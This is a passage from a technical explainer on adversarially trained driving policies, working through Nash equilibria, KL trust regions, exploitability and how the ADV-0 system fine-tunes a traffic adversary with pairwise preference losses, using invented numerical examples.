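# Nash equilibrium in adversarially trained control policies, and whether robustness extends beyond the training trust region

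## What are the ego policy, the adversary and the trust region?

Adversarial training prepares a control policy, the program that steers a car or a robot, for events that are rare in ordinary data. A second program, the adversary, produces difficult events during training and keeps adjusting them to whatever the policy currently handles worst. Many designs keep the adversary close to a statistical model of normal behaviour so that the events stay plausible. Designers of such methods describe the end point of training as a Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory, and argue that the policy will therefore also cope with distributions of events it did not train on.

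A cut-in happens when a vehicle in the next lane pulls across closely in front of a car that is following its lane at speed. Aggressive cut-ins almost never appear in recorded driving, as Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*. They belong to the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together matter for safety. The paper presents ADV-0, a system that trains driving policies against an adapting adversary.

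### Policy and return

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. At each time step it observes the state of the world (such as the car's speed and lane and the vehicles nearby), takes an action such as braking or steering, and receives a reward. The policy, π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice may be random, so *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines π(a|s) as the probability of choosing action a in state s. The ego policy is the policy being trained, named after the "ego vehicle", the car it drives. In ADV-0, the reward favours progress along the route and a steady speed, with heavy deductions for collisions and leaving the road.

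The return, J, is the discounted sum of the rewards in one episode, here one drive:

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much as the same reward now. J varies from drive to drive because traffic varies. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of J.

Rare events have little effect on an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one drive in 100 contains a cut-in. A brisk ego policy earns a return of 50 on an ordinary drive and 10 on a drive with a cut-in. A cautious ego policy, which leaves a longer gap, earns 49 and 40. The brisk policy averages 49.6 and the cautious one 48.9, so ordinary training would select the brisk policy. The cautious policy has the higher average only when cut-ins occur in more than about 3% of drives.

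### The adversary and its limits

An adversary changes the mix of drives. Let y stand for an event, meaning the trajectories of the other vehicles during one drive. The adversary chooses Q, a probability distribution over events, so as to lower the ego policy's average return. The training objective is then

max over π, min over Q, of E_Q[ J(π, y) ]

where E_Q is the average when events come from Q. For each ego policy there is some permitted Q that gives the lowest average return; training looks for the ego policy whose lowest average is highest.

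Without a limit on Q, this objective is useless. A vehicle that may do anything can always hit the car, so every ego policy ends in the same crash with much the same return, and the return doesn't separate good policies from bad ones. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in simulated robots that an adversary pushes off balance. Pinto and colleagues observe that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task, and that very large forces make learning unstable, while an adversary of zero strength amounts to ordinary training. Nie and colleagues describe the same problem in driving, where an overly aggressive attacker overwhelms the ego policy.

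Pinto and colleagues limit the adversary by capping the force it can apply. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) scales the adversary's action by a strength factor and adds it to the ego policy's action. Such limits bound how hard the adversary can push at any instant, but don't account for how likely that push is. They suit a robot on uneven ground better than they suit traffic, where any driver is physically able to cut in aggressively but few do. ADV-0 therefore ties the adversary to a prior, P, which is a reference distribution over events learned from ordinary driving data. The adversary may depart from P only by a limited amount, which must be measured in some unit.

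### KL divergence and the trust region

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / P(y) )

The sum runs over all events, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the example above, P gives a cut-in probability 0.01 and an uneventful drive 0.99. If the adversary raises the cut-in to 0.10, the divergence is 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99), which is 0.230 − 0.086, or 0.144 nats. Further increases cost more:

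| Share of drives with a cut-in | Divergence from the prior (nats) | Average return, brisk policy | Average return, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the prior) | 0 | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| 10% | 0.144 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 30.0 | 44.5 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping P and Q in the 10% case gives 0.071 nats instead of 0.144. ADV-0 puts the adversary's distribution, Q, first, so the divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an event outside the support of the prior, P. The support is the set of events to which a distribution gives positive probability. For example, if the prior gives zero probability to a vehicle reversing up a motorway, an adversary that produces one such vehicle in a billion drives has infinite divergence from the prior.

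The trust region is the set of all distributions Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ δ, a ball of radius δ around the prior P. With δ = 0.144, the adversary in the example can raise cut-ins to at most 10% of drives; with δ = 0.5, it can reach about 22%. Making the cut-in certain requires a radius of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue against the shortcut of sampling m possible outcomes and training on the worst. Putting all the probability on one of m equally likely outcomes gives a divergence of ln m nats. With 32 samples that is about 3.5 nats, so the shortcut falls outside any trust region with a smaller radius.

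### Radius or temperature

A designer can impose the limit in a constrained form, with a fixed radius δ, or in a penalised form, which has no hard boundary and charges the adversary for distance. In the penalised form the adversary minimises

E_Q[ J(π, y) ] + τ · D(Q‖P)

The temperature τ is the penalty, in units of return, for each nat of distance from the prior. A low temperature lets the adversary move far from the prior. This penalised form has an explicit solution, the Gibbs adversary, which multiplies the prior probability of each event by exp(−J/τ) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. ADV-0 starts from the constrained problem and trains with the penalised one.

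A given temperature corresponds to a given radius only for one ego policy at a time, as the invented numbers show. The brisk policy loses 40 points of return to a cut-in. Against it, a temperature of 16.7 produces an adversary with 10% cut-ins, exactly what a radius of 0.144 nats allows. The cautious policy loses only 9 points to a cut-in. Against this policy, the adversary still raises cut-ins to 10% under the fixed radius. Under the fixed temperature it raises them to just 1.7%, at a distance of 0.002 nats, because each nat now reduces the return by much less. So a fixed temperature does not keep the size of the trust region constant. The distance shrinks as the ego policy loses its weaknesses, and would grow again if the policy acquired a new weakness that sharply reduced its return.

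Kim and Sreenath go the other way: they hold the radius and look for the temperature that fits it. They rely on a standard identity for the worst average inside a KL ball,

min over Q in the ball of E_Q[V] = max over τ of { −τ · ln E_P[exp(−V/τ)] − τδ }

where V is the value that the adversary pushes down, in their method the expected future return from the next state. (They work with 1/τ, an inverse temperature.) A search over whole distributions becomes a search over one number. For the brisk policy and a radius of 0.144, with the return of the drive as V, the right-hand side peaks at τ = 16.7 and equals 46.0, the figure in the table. Because the right temperature changes with the state and with the policy, Kim and Sreenath train a small network to predict it.

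### The step-size trust region

Reinforcement learning also uses "trust region" in a different sense, for a limit on how much a policy may change in one update. This usage goes back to *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), by Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015). Each update uses data from the old policy to estimate how well a new policy would perform, and the estimate is reliable only when the two policies behave alike. TRPO therefore maximises the estimated improvement subject to a cap, again written δ, on the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) calls the set of policies under that cap the "trust region" and calls δ the step size.

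Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a successor that needs less computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. They also tried a KL penalty. A single fixed coefficient rarely suits different problems, or even one problem from start to finish, so one version doubles the coefficient after too long a step and halves it after too short a one. On seven simulated robot tasks, clipping did better than either a fixed or an adaptive penalty. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that the clipped objective has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample.

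PPO is one of the algorithms that can train the ego policy in ADV-0, so a single training run can contain both kinds of region. The step-size region limits the ego policy's actions and is re-centred on the new policy after every update, so many small updates may take the policy far from where it started. The ball around the prior limits the traffic and has a fixed centre. Claims that a policy is robust within the trust region concern this ball, so a small PPO step size is irrelevant to them.

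### The game and its equilibrium

The formal setting is a zero-sum Markov game, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) calls the foundation of robust reinforcement learning. Two players observe the current state, and each takes an action. The game is "Markov" because the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the two actions. The ego policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In the driving case, one player steers and brakes the car while the other moves the surrounding vehicles. The penalised form is also a zero-sum Markov game if the term τ · D(Q‖P) counts as part of the score over which the players compete. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), Lloyd Shapley introduced these games, also called stochastic games, in 1953 and proved that they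 have an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, developed the idea for any number of players who act independently, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had earlier worked out a theory of two-person zero-sum games. Write J(π, Q) for the average return of ego policy π when events come from Q. In the constrained game, a pair (π\*, Q\*) is an equilibrium if

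J(π, Q\*) ≤ J(π\*, Q\*) ≤ J(π\*, Q)

for every ego policy π and every Q in the trust region. The left-hand inequality means that no other ego policy does better against Q\*. The right-hand one means that no other permitted adversary does more damage to π\*. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle point, since the return is at a peak in one direction and at the bottom of a valley in the other.

### Where the method comes from

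Robust control, a branch of engineering older than deep learning, designs controllers for the most harmful disturbance within stated bounds, and treats errors in the engineer's own model as one more disturbance. Robust Markov decision processes apply the same idea to sequential decisions. The designer specifies a nominal model of how states follow one another and a set of alternatives within some radius of it, then scores each policy by its return under the worst alternative. Chi and colleagues list several distances that can define this radius, including KL divergence. In their formulation the radius applies separately to every state and action, whereas ADV-0 limits the distribution over whole trajectories, so the two radii can't be compared directly. For example, a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows up to 1 nat over a drive of 100 steps.

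Small problems with few states can be solved exactly. For larger ones, Pinto and colleagues trained a second learner instead of calculating the worst case. In five simulated tasks, an adversary network applied forces to a robot, for instance to the feet of a two-legged walker. The robot's policy and the adversary took turns learning, each while the other was frozen. Pinto and colleagues wanted the adversary to keep learning because a policy that faces a fixed adversary can overfit to its particular pushes. They aimed for the equilibrium of the zero-sum Markov game but did not solve for it, because the computation required by known methods grew exponentially with the number of available actions. They trained both networks with TRPO, which limited the step size of each update, but they did not use a KL ball around a prior. ADV-0 also alternates training, but it constrains the adversary with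 a learned model of traffic instead of the cap on force that Pinto and colleagues used.

The remaining questions are what return a Nash equilibrium guarantees the ego policy while the adversary stays inside the trust region, and what happens to that return when events come from a distribution outside it.

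## What does a Nash equilibrium promise the ego policy?

A Nash equilibrium guarantees the ego policy a minimum average return against every adversary in the permitted set. This minimum depends on which events the set contains and on what the adversary can see before it moves.

### The floor

The floor follows from the saddle-point inequality:

J(π, Q\*) ≤ J(π\*, Q\*) ≤ J(π\*, Q)

The middle term, v, is the value of the game. The right-hand half means that v is the lowest average return π\* can get against any distribution in the permitted set. This holds even if the designer freezes π\* after training and an adversary then studies it for years.

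The left-hand half shows that no other policy has a higher floor. The worst case of a policy π, over all permitted distributions, can't be better than its return against Q\* in particular, so

min over Q of J(π, Q) ≤ J(π, Q\*) ≤ v

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument to computer games. A company releases a fixed computer player, and an attacker trains an opponent to beat it. If the released player is at equilibrium, the attacker cannot train a stronger opponent than the equilibrium one, and the company knows the worst average result in advance.

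The argument doesn't require the ego policy to have met an adapting adversary. Adaptation during training is a way to find π\*, and the guarantee applies to the resulting fixed policy. Training against many successive adversaries gives a policy a floor of v only if it ends up at equilibrium, and a policy derived by hand can have the same floor without any training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* conflates the training process with the guarantee when it describes ADV-0. It states the goal as an equilibrium at which the ego policy is robust to the worst distributions from a "continuously evolving adversary policy", but at an equilibrium neither player has a reason to change. The paper then relates performance at the equilibrium to other distributions "within the trust region", which is where the inequality applies.

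### Brake or swerve

A small game with invented returns shows where the floor comes from. A hazard appears, and the ego policy must brake or swerve before it observes what the other cars will do. The adversary either makes the lead car stop or makes a side car cut in.

| Ego policy | Lead car stops | Side car cuts in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Always swerve | 6 | 0 | 0 |
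| Brake or swerve at random, half and half | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the ego policy brakes with probability p, its average return is 6 − 4p when the lead car stops and 8p when the side car cuts in. Since raising p lowers the first return and raises the second, the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/2, and both are then 4. At equilibrium, the adversary stops the lead car in two thirds of drives. Braking and swerving then both average 4, so the ego policy cannot raise its average return by changing p, and the value of the game is 4.

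A policy that always makes the same choice can guarantee at most 2, by braking. The floor of 4 therefore requires the policy to choose at random when it acts. If a designer trains a policy that randomises but deploys a version that always takes a single preferred action, that floor no longer holds.

The floor is also an average, so individual drives can fall well below it. Against the equilibrium adversary, one drive in six combines a swerve with a cut-in and ends with a return of 0.

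### Debris on the road and mild traffic

The policy's floor of 4 does not cover events that the adversary could not choose in training, such as debris on the road. If braking on debris gives −10 and swerving gives 5, the half-and-half policy averages −2.5 when it meets debris. This is consistent with the theorem, whose inequality applies only to events in the permitted set. The average return over all drives falls gradually as debris becomes more common, from 4 with no debris to 3.94 when 1% of drives contain it and 3.35 when 10% do.

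The designer could add debris to the permitted set and solve the game again. The new equilibrium policy brakes in only 22% of drives, and the value of the game falls from 4 to 1.74. With a larger permitted set, the policy's floor holds against more of what the adversary might do, but the floor can only fall or stay the same because the adversary has more options. It can therefore be too low to be useful, even at equilibrium.

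Shrinking the set has the opposite effect. Suppose the prior is mild traffic in which the lead car stops in 10% of drives and the side car cuts in during the other 90%. With a trust region of radius 0.154 nats, the adversary can raise stops to at most 30% of drives. Braking is the better choice throughout that region, so the equilibrium policy always brakes and has a floor of 6.2. Randomising becomes worthwhile only when the radius reaches 0.93 nats, where the adversary can stop the lead car in two thirds of drives. At that radius the value drops to 4, which the half-and-half policy attains.

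The half-and-half policy's protection against an adversary also lowers its performance when there is no adversary. In mild traffic it still averages 4, because it earns 4 from either event. Always braking would average 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4, which is 3.4 points more.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the best available floor:

exploitability of π = v − min over Q of J(π, Q)

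In the game with two events, always braking has an exploitability of 2, always swerving has 4, and the half-and-half policy has 0. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) defines exploitability as the worst-case return with its sign reversed. That definition differs from the one used here only by the constant v, so both rank policies in the same order.

Liu and colleagues prove that the ego policy in any equilibrium pair minimises exploitability. They study a game in which, at each step, another agent follows an attacker's policy with some fixed probability and its own normal policy otherwise. The proof uses only the two halves of the saddle-point inequality above: the equilibrium policy's worst case equals v, and no other policy's worst case exceeds v. The same argument therefore covers a trust region around a traffic prior, provided that the game has an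 equilibrium.

They also point out that an equilibrium is more than a designer needs, because it requires the attacker's strategy to be unexploitable as well. For example, the half-and-half policy and an adversary that always stops the lead car are not in equilibrium, since the ego policy could earn 6 by swerving. The half-and-half policy still earns at least 4 against any adversary. A designer who wants a robust car therefore needs the ego policy to converge, but not the adversary.

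Doing well against one strong adversary is much weaker evidence of robustness. An ego policy trained only against the stopping lead car learns to swerve and earns 6 against it, but its worst-case payoff is now 0. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining against a particular attacker can overfit in this way. Guo and colleagues add that the attacker can train again against the new policy. If each side keeps retraining against the other, they can cycle through the same policies.

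Exploitability is hard to measure outside small games because it requires finding the worst permitted adversary. Liu and colleagues could search the whole game tree for Kuhn poker, a much simplified form of poker. For RoboSumo, in which simulated robots wrestle, they trained attackers with reinforcement learning instead. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might do more damage. For example, Guo and colleagues describe how attackers trained with the first published method won only a low share of their games, while attackers trained with a later method, which also rewarded them for disturbing the victim's choice of actions, won far more.

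Training can at best approximate an equilibrium, which lowers the ego policy's guaranteed return. In the approximate equilibrium that Guo and colleagues define, neither player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. The best reply to the adversary the ego policy trained with earns at least v, so the ego policy earns at least v − ε against that adversary. A different adversary can lower this return by at most another ε, so the guaranteed return is at least v − 2ε. If ε is 0.5 in the brake-or-swerve game, the guarantee falls from 4 to 3.

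### What the adversary sees and when it moves

So far, the adversary has had access to the ego policy's action probabilities but not to the sampled action. Changing that assumption changes the floor on the ego policy's return, even though the returns in the table stay the same.

| Order of play | Best ego policy | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary sees the action, then chooses the event | Always brake | 2 |
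| Neither sees the other's choice | Brake or swerve, half and half | 4 |
| The ego policy sees the event, then acts | Swerve if the lead car stops, brake if the side car cuts in | 6 |

An adversary that sees the ego's action before choosing its own can stop when the ego brakes and cut in when the ego swerves, so randomising no longer helps. The half-and-half policy averages only 1 against this adversary, even though both events were already in the permitted set. Giving the adversary new information can therefore push the payoff below the floor, just as giving it a new event can.

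Guo and colleagues base their method on the minimax theorem, which covers the middle row. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, a player can guarantee the same expected payoff whether they or their opponent must first announce a mixed strategy, meaning the probabilities of choosing each move. It still matters a great deal whether one player sees the other's actual move before choosing.

Research on robust Markov decision processes has names for these cases. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) call an adversary SA-rectangular if it can choose the next-state probabilities separately for every state and action, which amounts to seeing the action first. An S-rectangular adversary must make one choice for each state, covering all the actions together. Their example is a shop that reorders stock. An adversary can reasonably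 vary customer demand with the stock on the shelves, but an SA-rectangular one could also react to the order just placed, lowering demand after a large order and raising it after a small one, which real customers can't do.

The choice of model determines whether the ego policy should randomise. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, study an adversary that observes the policy and then picks a counter-policy, subject to a KL ball of radius δ around the normal probabilities for every state and action. Against this adversary, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. Against S-rectangular adversaries, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the middle row of the table. For learned adversaries, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reduces the question to whether the adversary's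 network receives the ego policy's action as an input, which a programmer can check.

Memory can also help the ego policy, depending on what the adversary may choose. Suppose the adversary must pick one of the two events and repeat it in every drive. An ego policy with memory can learn which event it faces and respond, earning close to 6 or 8 per drive in the long run. If the adversary may instead commit to a fixed mix, it can stop the lead car with probability two thirds in each drive, and learning cannot raise the ego policy's average above 4. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) show more generally that a randomising policy needs no memory to be optimal when an S-rectangular adversary chooses from a convex set, where any mixture of two permitted choices is also permitted. They also construct games with non-convex sets in which a policy that learns from past play beats every memoryless one.

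The ego policy may also need to depend on more than the current state if the adversary can't see that state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which transitions are deterministic once both sides have chosen, so the adversary can deduce the state at every step except the first. The decision maker needs a separate rule for the first step, but can follow a single rule based on the current state after that.

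In Pinto and colleagues' robot game, both players act at every time step, but ADV-0's adversary chooses once per drive. For a given road layout and starting traffic, a generator proposes candidate trajectories for the other vehicle. The system scores each candidate against the ego policy's most recent drives in the same scene, using geometric checks for progress and collisions instead of a new simulation. It then picks one at random, favouring those with low estimated returns. The adversary therefore has a record of how the ego policy tends to drive but does not see the action it is about to take. Once the drive starts, the ego policy can react to the chosen trajectory, but the adversary can't change it.

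A floor for this game would cover only traffic that commits to its path in advance, but human drivers react. A driver who sees the ego car begin to swerve may speed up or brake. The resulting trajectory may be ordinary on its own, yet timed worse for the ego car than any a committed adversary would have produced. In the brake-or-swerve game, letting the adversary react instead of committing in advance cuts the half-and-half policy's return from 4 to 1.

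### Fixing the policy or adapting it in use

The equilibrium policy gets 4 in mild traffic, where braking gets 7.4, and this gap is the main argument for letting a policy keep learning after deployment. In *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) call equilibrium strategies overly conservative against opponents of limited rationality, because they don't try to exploit the opponent's weaknesses. They add that the obvious alternative, a best response to an estimated model of the opponent, has no safety guarantee when the estimate is wrong.

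*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different measure of success, called regret. Regret is the total return the best single policy would have earned against the adversaries encountered, minus the total the deployed policies earned. In the brake-or-swerve game, the half-and-half policy has zero exploitability, but its regret grows by 3.4 with every drive in mild traffic.

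Their method prepares a small set of policies in training, each useful against some attack that the others handle badly. In use, it draws one policy at random for each episode and shifts the odds towards those that have earned high returns. With K policies and episodes of H steps, each worth at most 1, the average regret over T episodes relative to the best policy in the set is at most

2H · √(K ln K / T)

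With five policies, the bound is 20% of the maximum return after 800 episodes and falls to 5% after about 13,000. In experiments, the method learned faster than the bound implies, finding the best of its policies within 800 episodes.

Liu, Deng and colleagues tested sets of five policies on four simulated robots whose observations an attacker could distort. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, their adaptive method scored 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under the strongest attack. WocaR-PPO, a fixed policy trained for the worst case, scored 4,156 and 2,722. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the adaptive method scored 3,652 without an attack and WocaR-PPO scored 3,616. On the HalfCheetah robot, WocaR-PPO did better against one of the learned attacks. The adaptive method also did better on a four-legged robot when the attacker kept switching between attacking and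 not attacking.

These results support adaptation over the fixed policies that current training produces. They don't show that adaptation beats an equilibrium policy in the worst case, because none of the fixed policies was known to be at equilibrium. On Walker2d, the adaptive method more than doubled the fixed policy's return under the strongest attack, which suggests the fixed policy was far below the best achievable worst-case return.

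The paper also contains two negative results that support the opposing argument. When regret is measured against every possible policy instead of a small prepared set, no algorithm can guarantee a regret bound that is polynomial in the size of the problem and grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In some problems with just two states and two actions, any prepared set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a substantial gap that some attacker can exploit.

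Defenders of equilibrium play reply that an adversary can exploit a policy that adapts. An ego policy that learns to brake in mild traffic raises its return from 4 to 7.4, but its worst-case return falls from 4 to 2. An adversary that knows this can produce cut-ins until the ego policy has settled on braking, then start stopping the lead car. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, measured the effect in two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". In each robot, two programs controlled different joints of the same body, one rewarded for moving forward and the other for moving backward. The forward-moving program adapted to one opponent from ten recorded episodes, while a second opponent trained to exploit the program as it changed.

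Below, an adaptation score of 1 means the policy performs as well as one trained directly against the first opponent. A robustness score of 1 means it performs as well as one trained against a varied group of five opponents, which Shen and How used to approximate equilibrium play.

| Method | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train directly against the first opponent | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
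| Train against the group only | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Train against a learned model of the first opponent | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| The same, with the model held close to the group | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The program was easier to exploit after adapting to the learned model without restriction than after training directly against the first opponent. Keeping the model close to the group restored most of the robustness and kept at least half of the benefit of adapting.

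In the brake-or-swerve game, the ego policy gains 1.7 points in mild traffic for every point its floor drops when it brakes more often. For example, braking in 75% of drives earns 5.7 in mild traffic and has a floor of 3. A designer can therefore set a limit on exploitability and let the policy adapt within it. Li and Huang (2026) do this for small card games in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Their program builds a cautious model of the opponent from observed play, computes a strategy that exploits it, and then calculates the most that any opponent could win against that strategy. It plays the strategy only if that loss is within the limit. The guarantee holds even against an opponent that knows the strategy and adapts to it. A wrong model can reduce the program's winnings but can't push the loss past the limit.

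In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, this method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waited for firm evidence before departing from equilibrium play. A cruder method, which mixed equilibrium play with a full best response, reached 13.6 times the permitted exploitability. But the certificate requires an exact search of the whole game. For a driving simulator with continuous trajectories, a designer would have to use the strongest adversary that training could find instead, and the budget would be only as reliable as the search for that adversary.

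A policy also has to experience an event before it can adapt to it. If one drive in 100 contains a dangerous cut-in, 800 drives contain about eight, and the car has to survive the first. For such rare events, a performance floor from the first drive is more useful than a policy that improves with repetition. When traffic conditions last for weeks, as in a city where drivers habitually leave small gaps, adaptation has time to help.

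Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for a large game. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that because computed strategies are exploitable anyway, measuring safety against a perfect one is too strict. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, measure safety against the worst-case payoff of the player's actual strategy instead of the value of the game. For example, an ego policy that brakes in 60% of drives has a worst-case payoff of 3.6, so an adaptive version would have to guarantee 3.6 instead of the game's value of 4.

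## How does ADV-0 train against an adapting adversary?

ADV-0 searches for the equilibrium by training its two players in turn. In the inner loop, the ego policy stays fixed while the adversary learns to produce traffic in which that policy earns a low return. In the outer loop, the adversary stays fixed while the ego policy learns to drive in that traffic. In Pinto and colleagues' robot game, the adversary learned from scratch by reinforcement learning and had to produce only a few forces. Nie and colleagues report that an adversary of this type failed to converge in their preliminary experiments, where it had to produce whole trajectories amid noisy real traffic. ADV-0 therefore starts from a network that can already predict how vehicles move, and adjusts it by comparing pairs of its predictions.

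### Proposing and scoring attacks

The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of recorded urban traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. Nie and colleagues rebuild the scenes in the MetaDrive driving simulator and train on 400 of them. One background vehicle in each scene acts as the adversary.

DenseTNT, a neural network pretrained to forecast vehicle motion, proposes K = 32 candidate trajectories for the adversary's vehicle, based on the road map and the traffic at the start. A frozen copy of the network provides the prior, P. Training updates a second copy, which outputs the adversary's distribution, Q.

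Measuring the ego policy's true return against every candidate would take 32 simulations per scene, so ADV-0 estimates it with a geometric proxy. It caches the ego policy's five most recent drives in each scene, lays each candidate over them, and checks at every step whether the outlines of the two vehicles overlap. A cached drive earns one point per metre of progress and 10 points for completing the route, and loses 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road. Scoring stops when the ego vehicle completes the route, collides or leaves the road. The candidate's estimated return is the average over the five drives. If a scene has no cached drives yet, the ego policy first drives through it once with the recorded traffic.

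Suppose, with invented numbers, that all five cached drives cover 50 metres and complete the route, for a score of 60 each:

| Candidate trajectory | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Misses all five cached drives | 60 |
| Hits all five after 40 metres | 30 |
| Hits two of the five after 10 metres | 36 |
| Hits all five after 10 metres | 0 |

The lowest estimates go to vehicles that get in the way early and on most of the ego policy's usual paths.

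Because cached drives can't react, two candidates that miss every cached path get the same estimate, even if one would make the ego policy brake hard or swerve off the road. The proxy also omits the simulator's speed bonus, which adds 0.1 times the ego policy's speed to its reward at every step. If speed is in metres per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s earns one point per step for progress and another for speed, but the proxy counts only the point for progress.

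The proxy also does not discount later rewards. The ego policy trains with a discount factor of 0.99, so a crash at the end of a 90-step drive counts 40% as much as a crash at the start. The proxy deducts the full 10 points for both. Its estimates still put candidates in roughly the right order, and their rank correlation with simulated returns is 0.77.

### Deriving the Gibbs adversary

Nie and colleagues first define the adversary's aim as making it likely that the return falls below a safety threshold. Such a target is hard to learn from, because most candidates miss the threshold and give no hint of which change would help. They replace it with the return itself, which leads to the penalised objective introduced earlier. For a fixed ego policy, with J(y) as its return in event y, the adversary minimises

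E_Q[ J(y) ] + τ · D(Q‖P)

To prove that the Gibbs adversary is the best choice, write it as

Q\*(y) = P(y) · exp(−J(y)/τ) / Z

where the rescaling constant Z is the sum of P(y) · exp(−J(y)/τ) over all events. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the return in terms of Q\*:

J(y) = −τ · ln( Q\*(y)/P(y) ) − τ · ln Z

Substituting this for J(y) in the objective, and writing out the KL divergence, gives

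E_Q[J] + τ · D(Q‖P) = τ · E_Q[ ln(Q/P) − ln(Q\*/P) ] − τ · ln Z = τ · D(Q‖Q\*) − τ · ln Z

The adversary cannot change the last term, since Z depends only on the prior, the temperature and the ego policy. The divergence D(Q‖Q\*) is never negative and equals zero only when Q = Q\*, so the Gibbs adversary is the unique best choice.

The brisk policy from the first example loses 40 points to a cut-in. At τ = 16.7, the formula multiplies the odds of a cut-in by exp(40/16.7), or about 11, which gives the 10% share found earlier.

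Z is easy to calculate with two events, but with real trajectories it would require the ego policy's return in every possible future of the scene. Calculating the exact probability of any single trajectory under Q\* would require the same returns.

### Learning from pairs

Z is the same for every future of a given scene, so it disappears when the adversary compares two of them. Let w be the future with the lower return, which the adversary prefers, and l the one with the higher return. Subtracting the two expressions for J gives

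J(l) − J(w) = τ · [ ln( Q\*(w)/P(w) ) − ln( Q\*(l)/P(l) ) ]

In the cut-in example, the bracket is ln(0.10/0.01) − ln(0.90/0.99), or 2.40. Multiplying by 16.7 recovers the 40-point difference in return without using Z.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns this difference into a probability. It gives w a chance of σ(J(l) − J(w)) of being the preferred future, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). ADV-0 puts its trainable network Q in place of Q\* and minimises

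−ln σ( τ · [ ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) − ln( Q(l)/P(l) ) ] )

The loss can be computed because both copies of the network can calculate the probability of a given trajectory. It falls when the trainable copy raises the probability of w, relative to the prior, by more than that of l. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this technique, called direct preference optimisation, in 2023 to train language models on human preferences. ADV-0 uses estimated returns instead of human judgements.

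The loss leads to the Gibbs adversary only if the labels are random, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so that the future with the lower return usually wins a comparison but sometimes loses. ADV-0 always labels the future with the lower estimated return as the winner. For a fixed ego policy, the loss then keeps falling as the winner's probability grows relative to the loser's, so it has no minimum at Q\*. How far the generator moves from the prior depends on the size and number of its updates as well as on τ. ADV-0 doesn't measure this distance or enforce a radius δ.

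ADV-0 uses a pair of trajectories only if their estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and they are more than 2 metres apart. This removes comparisons that the proxy's errors could reverse. The exact margin matters little. Ego policies crashed in 24.0% of test drives with a margin of 5, 24.4% with a margin of 8 and 25.5% with no margin.

Fine-tuning the generator matters because a set of 32 candidates usually misses rare manoeuvres. A manoeuvre with a probability of 0.1% appears among the candidates in only 3% of scenes, but in 48% if fine-tuning raises its probability to 2%. As the ego policy improves, its remaining weaknesses tend to lie among manoeuvres that the original network almost never proposes. Nie and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the share of attacks belonging to rare clusters of behaviour from 14% to 25%.

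### Training the ego policy

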